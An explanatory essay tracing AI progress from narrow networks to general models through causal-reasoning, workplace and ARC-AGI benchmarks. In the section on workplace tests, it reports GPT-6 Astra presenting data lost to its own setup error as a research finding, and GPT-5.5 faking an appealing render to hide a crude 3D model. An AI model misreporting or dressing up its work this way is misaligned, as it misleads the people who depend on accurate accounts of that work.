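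Adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. An agent can predict how a whole situation will develop without knowing which of two simultaneous features drives the other, and it can plan from that prediction until someone interferes with one of the features. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) generalised the result to agents that do well only on average and choose partly at random. When such an agent fully observes its environment, its choices approximately reveal the effects of its actions, but they generally do not settle counterfactual questions, for the same reason that the drug trial could not.

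### Reciting or reasoning?

Language models could soon reach state-of-the-art accuracy on causal reasoning benchmarks, a finding that Richens and Everitt credit to a 2023 paper by Emre Kıcıman and others. But a model may correctly answer that smoking causes cancer because its training text says so, and still be unable to work out the causes in a system that nobody has written about.

Zečević and colleagues conjectured that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the causal fact was in its training data, so it recites causal knowledge like a parrot. People also learn most causal facts by reading, and recited facts can still guide good decisions. The conjecture matters for unfamiliar problems, where the model would have no fact to recite.

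One way to separate reasoning from recall is to ask about invented words. Zečević and colleagues asked models about chains of causes between things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, while GPT-4 got all six. On 20 questions about chains of letters, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, GPT-3 scored 45% and GPT-4 100%. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 had trained on an earlier version of the letter questions, which were public by then. They raised no such doubt about the invented words, and GPT-4's answers to those questions are hard to reconcile with the conjecture, although the questions were very easy.

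*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much harder test called Corr2Cause. Each of its more than 200,000 questions lists which of two to six variables correlate and which are independent, rules out hidden variables, and gives a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim must be true. Suppose A and C each correlate with B but are independent of each other. A and C would correlate if they were linked by a chain through B or if B caused them both, so A and C must both cause B. With the right assumptions and a third variable, observational data can sometimes show which variable causes which.

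Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so a program could score about 85% by always answering "invalid". Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are right with the share of valid claims that it finds. Random guessing scored 20.4 out of 100 and GPT-4 scored 29.1. Fine-tuning raised the best model to 94.7, but the model had learned a shortcut, and its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the claims and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X.

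Models that reason at length before answering did much better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini on Corr2Cause without fine-tuning. It scored 66.3 with a single set of instructions and 83.8 when they split the problem into four stages. The instructions spelled out a standard algorithm for finding causes, so the scores show that the model could reason about causes when given a method, but not that it would have found the method itself.

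### A high score that proved little

CLadder, another test from 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. A program generates a small causal system, computes the correct answer and turns the problem into a yes-or-no question in English. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), some questions are designed to contradict real-world knowledge and others use randomly generated variables, so that a model cannot rely on facts it has read. Early models scored slightly above chance, and by 2026 the leading reasoning models regularly exceeded 90%.

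Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that the rise proved very little. They generated 9,866 new questions with the same program and looked for shortcuts. Many questions give the probability of an outcome without and then with a treatment, and ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the causal structure. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 87% using only superficial features of the text.

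They then removed the description of the causal structure and the background conditions, without which nobody could derive the answers. The accuracy of five leading models fell by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed the probabilities, either alone or along with this information, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Tiny changes sometimes had a much larger effect. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

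Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned the program's patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. They make a strong case that a high score on CLadder is not evidence of causal reasoning, but a weaker case that the models were not reasoning at all. A careful person who knew that 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover, but didn't know the causal structure, would also guess that the treatment helps if they had to answer.

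The models also scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactuals from other researchers, where guessing would score about 50%. But the random forest scored 79.1% on it after training only on CLadder. So CounterBench also contains superficial clues, and what the models learned from CLadder was not the same set of clues that the forest found.

Open-ended counterfactuals are also still difficult. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that models had trouble following the consequences of an imagined change through several interacting mechanisms. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were far from perfect. Models were more reliable on scientific and technical scenarios than on others.

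### Letting the models experiment

In 2018, Pearl told Quanta Magazine that machine learning impressed him, then asked what came next: "Can you have a robot scientist that would plan an experiment"? Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *ACED*, which put language models in charge of simulated production systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. Each system has about 25 controls, and the model may run 15 experiments before it recommends a repair.

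The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is unreliable here. The passive data are often misleading too. In some systems, a control correlates with higher output even though turning it up lowers output. A repair passes if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement. To succeed overall, the model must also give a largely correct account of the causes.

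GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%. The results varied greatly with the causal structure. The table gives the share of systems in which the recommended repair worked, whether or not the explanation was right:

| Causal structure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
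| Only one control reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 65% |
| A control improves the reported output but not the real one | 78% | 72% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 3% |
| Two independent causes, both needing repair | 6% | 2% |

The third row is the closest to Pearl's charge, because a system that only fitted a curve to the passive data would turn the control the wrong way. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in more than half of these cases. Chen and colleagues found that the strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right setting or combination. Models that did try a working repair almost always recommended it, so their main weakness was searching for a repair rather than telling correlation from causation.

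The same models could perform very differently on another part of the benchmark, where a model can gather data to answer a specific question. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 98% of the basic yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-6 Astra answered 62% correctly. Scores may depend heavily on how researchers connect a model to its tools. On the harder questions in that part, GPT-6 Astra scored 41% when the researchers divided its work into separate stages, and 77% when it worked from a single set of instructions and could write code.

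Pearl was right that a system needs more than correlations to choose a repair, and these models got the rest by running experiments. They descend from the networks he criticised and are still trained largely by fitting a curve to text, yet the best of them can now do part of the work he set for a robot scientist. They do it unreliably and nearly always fail when a system has two separate faults.

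## Why did each task need its own network, and how did that end?

The models that repaired simulated greenhouses can also translate, write software and answer exam questions, whereas in 2015 each of those tasks needed its own network.

Each task needed its own network partly because designers fixed the network's inputs and outputs before training. The CIFAR-10 classifier, for instance, could not take a French sentence as input or produce an English one as output. The training signal was also specific to one task, since labels such as "cat" and "truck" don't help a network learn chess.

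Engineers could partly work around both problems. They often took a network trained on ImageNet, kept the early layers that respond to edges and textures, replaced the output layer, and fine-tuned the result on other images, such as X-rays. But this usually produced another single-task network, because the new training damaged the network's ability to do the original task.

### How new training overwrites old skills

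A network with two weights is enough to show how training on one task can damage performance on another. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. In task A, the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. Gradient descent raises the weights equally and stops at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. In task B, the inputs (1, 0) should give 0. Only w₁ affects that answer, so training on B lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now answers 1 on task A instead of 2, and the error on B does not reflect this mistake.

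The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2 solve both tasks, and gradient descent finds them if the examples of A and B are mixed throughout training. The network could therefore have kept both skills, and it lost one only because it learned the tasks one after the other. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, in a network that had learned to add one to other numbers and forgot how while it learned to add two.

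Mixing works only if the old examples are still available, so DeepMind tried other remedies. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues slowed changes to the weights that had mattered most for earlier tasks. With this method, one network learned ten Atari games in turn and kept much of its skill at each, though it did not match ten separate networks. Progressive Networks, from 2016, freeze the old network and add a new copy for each task, with connections from the old copies to the new one. This preserves what was learned earlier, but Kansky, Silver and colleagues pointed out in *Schema Networks* (2017) that the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks, so a hundred tasks need about a hundred times as many weights as ten.

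### One method and 49 networks

DeepMind's Atari players were the decade's best example of a general method that produced narrow systems. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a network the last four screens of a game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It returned one number for each joystick action that the game allowed, of which there were between 4 and 18. Each number, Q(s, a), estimates how much reward will follow if the player takes action a in situation s. Training moves the estimate towards

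r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the sign of the change in score (+1, 0 or −1), s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and a move leaves the score unchanged but leads to a situation where the best action has a value of 1, the target is 0.99. In this way, credit for a point passes back one step at a time to the moves that led to it.

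Training could go wrong even within one game. While the player keeps moving left, for example, nearly all the new examples come from the left of the screen. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the last million frames and trained on random samples from them, the same remedy as mixing A and B.

Using the same design for every game, the method beat all earlier ones on six of seven games and a human expert on three. DeepMind extended it to 49 games in 2015 and reached human level on 29, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). DeepMind defined human level as 75% of a professional tester's score. In accounts of a "single network" that played 49 games, the phrase refers to a single design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which improved the method, explains that the algorithm learned each game separately, from 200 million frames and about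 a week on one graphics chip. At that rate, learning 49 games takes almost a year of computing and produces 49 networks, each useful for only one game.

### Moving the paddle

The networks did not even cope with small changes to their own game. In Breakout the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Kansky and colleagues, who worked at Vicarious, a company with a rival approach, trained a later DeepMind method called A3C on the standard game and then altered the game without any further training. They compared it with their own Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects. The table gives average scores:

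| Change to the game | A3C, screen only | A3C, with objects marked | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that jump elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A person who can play Breakout knows to keep the paddle under the ball, whatever the paddle's height. A3C trained with the paddle in only one row of the screen, where a rule tied to that row worked equally well, and it struggled when the paddle was raised. Marcus's networks had the same trouble with odd numbers after training on even ones, and in 2018 he used the raised paddle as one of his main examples.

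The experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. Kansky and colleagues report no score for A3C on the unaltered game, so readers can't tell how far its performance fell. It may not have played well to begin with, since it trained on only 200,000 frames, a fiftieth of what Mnih and colleagues had used. Kansky and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test, in which both programs trained until they stopped improving. Bricks of six colours earned a point, bricks of two colours lost one, and the bricks were arranged at random during training. For the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.8 points, while A3C showed no preference and averaged 1.6 at best.

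The Schema Network's designers also gave it a good deal of help by building in the assumption that the world consists of objects that affect their neighbours, and by giving it a list of the objects on the screen. Marking the objects for A3C made little difference in two of the four altered games, so information about objects was not enough without a design that used it.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

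DeepMind's board-game programs needed less human help with each version. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human moves, and its designers also supplied facts about each position, such as how many free points surrounded a group of stones. AlphaGo Zero used neither in 2017 and learned Go by playing against itself. Later that year, AlphaZero extended this method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

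AlphaZero's network looks at a position and returns a probability p for every move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search program uses these numbers to look ahead through hundreds of possible continuations, and from what it finds it calculates better move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

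The first term moves the forecast closer to the actual result, and the second moves the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better targets. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training on thousands of Google's chips.

DeepMind still trained a new network for each game. The Go network had 362 outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing, so none of them could represent a chess move. Chess needed 4,672 outputs and shogi 11,259.

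AlphaZero also needed the rules of the game to look ahead. MuZero, from 2019, instead learned to predict what reward a move would bring and what sort of situation would follow, and it used these predictions in its search. The method mastered Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games, with a separate network trained for each of the 60 games.

### The work people did first

Before training began, people had to notice a problem worth solving, decide what inputs the network would receive and what outputs it could produce, define success as a number, and collect examples or build a simulator. An algorithm then adjusted the weights. Sceptics thought the engineers' work was the part that took intelligence and that training was a very long calculation. Etzioni later said that a machine able to formulate its own learning problems would be one sign that general AI was near.

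Even the Atari player depended on such decisions. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the player saw only one frame in every three or four, depending on the game. Mnih and colleagues normally used every fourth frame, but at that rate the network never saw the blinking lasers in Space Invaders. A person noticed this and changed the setting for that game.

Games also suit this approach unusually well because they have a score, a short list of moves and a simulator that can run millions of times at almost no expense. A hospital ward has none of these, and success at Go did not help anyone describe a ward in a form AlphaZero could use.

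This was a fair account of who did what in 2017. But using it to argue that general AI was remote meant assuming that people would have to frame every new task from scratch. If one framing could cover thousands of tasks, they would need to do that work only once.

### One task that contains many others

An obvious way to get one network to do several jobs is to train it on all of them together. Google researchers did this in *One Model To Learn Them All* (2017). Their MultiModel learned eight tasks, including speech recognition, image classification, captioning, grammatical analysis and translation between English and both French and German. It beat many older specialised systems but not the best ones. On ImageNet, the right label was among its top five guesses 86% of the time, against 95% for the leading network. Tasks with little data benefited from being trained alongside the others. But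 the network needed a code word to specify which task to perform, and code words existed only for the eight it had been trained on.

Language models removed that restriction. Such a model learns the probability of a text one word (or piece of a word) at a time:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Many tasks are special cases of predicting how a text continues. To predict well, a model must translate after "The French word for cheese is", summarise after a long article followed by "In short", and add after "17 + 25 =". A specialised network learns P(output | input) for one fixed task, whereas a language model can learn P(output | input, task). The task description is also text, so a user can state a new task by writing it down.

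Language models largely removed these obstacles. Their inputs and outputs are still fixed, but they are now words, which can express almost any task. The next word in the text serves as the label, so training no longer depends on people labelling examples, a dependence that Dubhashi and Lappin had counted against deep learning. Overwriting is also less of a problem, because each batch of training text mixes recipes, court rulings and computer code, just as mixing A and B protected both skills.

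### Stating the task in words

OpenAI tested the idea in February 2019 with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and had trained on about eight million web pages. It had no training on any of the tasks the researchers tried. On a set of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", after an article. The summaries were poor, hardly better than three sentences picked at random, but the score fell by 6.4 points without the abbreviation, which showed that those few characters had prompted the network to summarize.

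GPT-3 followed in 2020 with more than a hundred times as many weights. OpenAI's researchers tested it with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The examples were part of the prompt, and the weights did not change. Some of the results:

| Task | Instruction only | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (% right) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
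| French to English (BLEU, a 0–100 measure of overlap with human translations) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Adding two-digit numbers (% right) | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Adding three-digit numbers (% right) | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Adding five-digit numbers (% right) | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |

Given several examples, GPT-3 scored higher on trivia than the best comparable system with special training. On other tasks it still did worse than the best specialised systems. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, it scored 71.8, slightly above a BERT fine-tuned for each task (69.0) and far below the best fine-tuned system (89.0). It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The addition scores also suggest that it had not learned the general rule for carrying digits. A sceptic in 2020 could reasonably conclude that GPT-3 could attempt many tasks but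 had only a shallow grasp of them.

DeepMind's Gato (2022) took the same approach beyond language. DeepMind turned images, joystick actions and robot arm movements into sequences of numbers, and trained one network with 1.2 billion weights to predict the next item in each sequence. Gato could caption photographs, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks, and matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. But it had learned most of the control tasks by imitating specialised agents that DeepMind had trained one task at a time, so it combined existing skills in one network rather than discovering them itself.

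A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions, as if it were on a page of exam problems. Training the model to follow instructions corrects this. In 2021 Google researchers fine-tuned a model on about 60 existing datasets rewritten as instructions, then tested it on types of task they had held back. It did better than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given any examples, so training on some instructions had helped it follow others.

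In 2022, OpenAI went further by fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then using reinforcement learning to make the model produce answers that people would prefer. Human judges preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The overwriting problem recurred, as the extra training lowered scores on some older tests, including translation. OpenAI reduced the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. ChatGPT, released that November, came from the same line of research.

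People still had to frame problems for machines, but this had become so easy that someone without any training could do it in a sentence. The sceptics were right that people did the framing in 2017, though that was a poor guide to how long AI would stay narrow.

### How general the models of late 2026 are

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists jobs that one model can do: filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, analysing scientific data, and building and testing a website. The model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

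General models can now also play games. Slay the Spire is a strategy game in which the player builds up a deck of cards over a long series of fights. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, which played by clicking on the screen as a person would, won 98%. At the hardest setting it won only 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The models had probably read a great deal about the game, which is almost ten years old, but Astra also won 35% of games at the hardest setting of a sequel released in 2026, which is somewhat easier than the original's hardest setting.

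In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) asked whether Anthropic's latest model counts as general AI and answered "almost". Mollick set the bar at being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, which leaves out physical work and most whole jobs. From one request, the model turned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. There were apparently no public instructions, so it read the code of the apps that control the device, then wrote six games for it. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about public building projects before bidding opened. It read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues, but Mollick stopped the experiment before anyone could find out whether the business would work. Choosing the problem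 was part of the task, so this is a small counterexample to the view that only people frame problems.

### Expert mathematics, unacceptable charts

The same models are uneven across tasks. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for over 160 years. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Also in November, the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

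Epoch's October round, with slightly older models, shows more clearly what goes wrong. It used 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, roughly the background that a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the points on the marking scheme. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if the work scored 100%, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece.

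The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 put far too much into one chart, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Astra's mistake was in deciding what to measure and noticing when the set-up is wrong, the part of the work that sceptics had always credited to people.

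Eleven tasks from one employer are a small sample, and allowing only one attempt is a strict test, since a new employee would normally get comments on a draft. Mollick found that feedback helped a lot. When Fable 5.2 rebuilt a famously hard 1941 literature course as a website, the first version was accurate but joyless. The model fixed each fault within minutes of getting feedback but caught none of them on its own. Epoch has already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

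The Remote Labor Index, a larger test, supports the same conclusion. It consists of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. In October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, according to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025). Within eight months, Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of 5.2, had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

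The time a project takes a person did not predict whether a model could do it. Models finished some digital art and programming projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or try out a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person does quickly. Models also differ from one another. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, but call it bad at software engineering.

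Part of the explanation is probably that reinforcement learning still needs a score. A computer can easily check a proof or count points in an Atari game, but no program can reliably tell whether a client would accept a bathroom design. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its projects and calibrated it on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a room, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the design file in the right program and look around, which current AI models still do poorly.

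## Can AI learn a task it has never seen?

The first of Marcus's ten concerns was that deep learning needs too much data. Critics said that a network could become highly skilled, but only by practising far more than any person would, so it would fail at a task for which nobody had collected examples or built a simulator. They often cited Frostbite, one of the 49 Atari games DeepMind used. The player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo block by block, and has to get inside before the temperature drops to zero.

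*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a 2017 paper by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and three colleagues, compared how much practice people and neural networks needed to learn video games. DeepMind's professional tester had practised each game for about two hours. The company's network had trained on 200 million frames of Frostbite, or about 925 hours of play at 60 frames a second, and still scored less than a tenth as much as the tester. Later versions of the method overtook the tester but started just as slowly, and one was hardly better than random button-pressing after five hours of play. Two of the researchers watched an expert on video for two minutes and matched the tester after at most 20 minutes of practice.

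The comparison leaves out most of what the people had already learned, including what they knew about ice, cold water, jumping and video games. Lake and his colleagues knew this, and argued that machines would need similar knowledge of objects and causes before they could learn as fast as people. In 2017, nobody knew whether a network could pick up that knowledge in training.

### Intelligence as efficiency

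François Chollet, who had said in 2017 that deep learning was reaching diminishing returns in vision and speech, turned the complaint into a definition two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough data or enough hand-written rules. Intelligence, on his definition, is how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. In simplified form:

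intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × novelty of the task) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Novelty here means how far the task goes beyond what the system has already seen. In the full version, Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, and nobody can calculate them exactly.

The formula shows why it is unclear whether people learn Frostbite more efficiently than networks do. Suppose a person and a network reach the same score, the person after 2 hours and the network after 925, and the network starts with no knowledge. If the person's prior knowledge is worth K hours of play, the person is more efficient only if K + 2 is less than 925, and nobody knows K. Chollet's solution was to design tasks that require only knowledge nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside.

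### Puzzles with coloured grids

The result was a collection of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A program receives the colours as numbers. In a simplified version of one puzzle, with 0 for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow, a pair looks like this:

```
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
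0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0   →    0 3 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0
```

Other pairs contain larger green outlines, some with gaps. The rule is to colour yellow any area that a green outline completely encloses. The solver then gets a new grid and must produce the whole answer. People take about 30 seconds on average.

Memorising should not help, because every puzzle has its own rule and the official test puzzles are secret. Each puzzle also gives too few examples for the statistical learning that worked on ImageNet. Some of the history below comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run contests on these tests. The language model scores come from a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. The systems were tested on different sets of hidden puzzles, so small differences between their scores mean little.

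| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2020 | Best of 913 teams in the first contest | about 20% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 2024 | Best system in the 2024 contest | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | o3 with 172 times as much computation | 87.5% |

The 2020 winner tried out huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, and was not a neural network. Several of the best entries in 2024 used test-time training, in which the network keeps adjusting its weights on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. The o3 model instead produced a long chain of reasoning before it answered.

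Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, four years of larger models and more text raised the score by only five percentage points. The foundation reports that even in March 2026, language models that answered without such reasoning still did poorly. So the critics had good grounds for saying that something was missing. But it arrived within five years of the test, through a different way of training and using the same kind of network. Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He also disclosed that o3 had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so the format was not new to it.

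### From 24% to 91% in a year

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but its rules combine several steps. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles to make sure that people could solve every one, and they took about five minutes per puzzle. That year's contest drew 1,455 teams. The best entry solved 24% of the hidden puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It was a network with four billion weights that its makers had trained on artificial puzzles and that kept training during the test.

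On December 4, 2026, the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had scored 91.25% on the contest's puzzles (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Three other teams also passed 85%, the foundation's target since 2024. Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). The contest's computers have no internet connection, so none of these teams could use a commercial model such as Claude or GPT. ARC Prize also requires the winners to publish their code.

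High scores on these puzzles may still depend on extensive practice. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, a secret test puzzle is no longer very new to the model. The foundation believes that leading models have had this kind of practice, whether or not their developers intended it. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's colours for two numbers, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although its instructions had mentioned neither the colours nor the test.

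This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC puzzles, but weaker evidence that this training explains its score, since knowing that 3 stands for green does not reveal a puzzle's rule. If practice explains much of the progress, then ARC-AGI-2 has the same weakness as Atari scores, because developers can get a high score by training on more data.

### Games without instructions

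ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is the foundation's attempt to make such preparation harder. It consists of small computer games without instructions, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out what these actions do and what counts as winning. One game is set in a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

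The foundation set up its own studio to make the games. Its designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games. The 110 they kept private are harder and mostly have different rules. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models and half are for the contest.

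Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used a game only if at least two of them completed every level. When it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

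A player's score depends on how many actions each level took. If a player needs a actions and the human baseline is h, then

level score = (h / a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation stops a model after five times the baseline, and it caps the credit for beating the baseline so that one lucky trick cannot distort the total. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

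Squaring makes the scale harsh at the bottom. Even so, a model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as the baseline, would score 6.7%. When the test appeared, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. The table gives later results on private games with the foundation's standard set-up:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
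| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Sceptics could have cited the March and May scores much as Etzioni had cited the eighth-grade science test, but they would have been out of date even sooner.

### Why the harness matters so much

A model needs a program called a harness to play a game. The harness shows the model each screen, sends its chosen action to the game, and controls how much of the past it can see. The foundation's standard harness is deliberately plain. The model is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, and its written reply carries over to the next turn.

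OpenAI looked into Sol's low scores in July and found two problems with the test harness. Reasoning models write private notes before they reply, and the harness deleted these after every action. Sol could see its past moves and short comments but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 screens.

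OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in this result, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just raised the record to 30.2%, but Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as saying that general settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for this test. He said that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but is acceptable if the foundation reports the settings and the cost.

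The foundation had a good reason to prefer a plain harness, since a clever one can contain much of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, but in yet another the model scored 0% with or without it. By the end of July, several harnesses had reached 99% or more on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. Such results are weaker evidence that a model can learn new games, because anyone can study the public ones in advance. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on them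 by replaying human moves.

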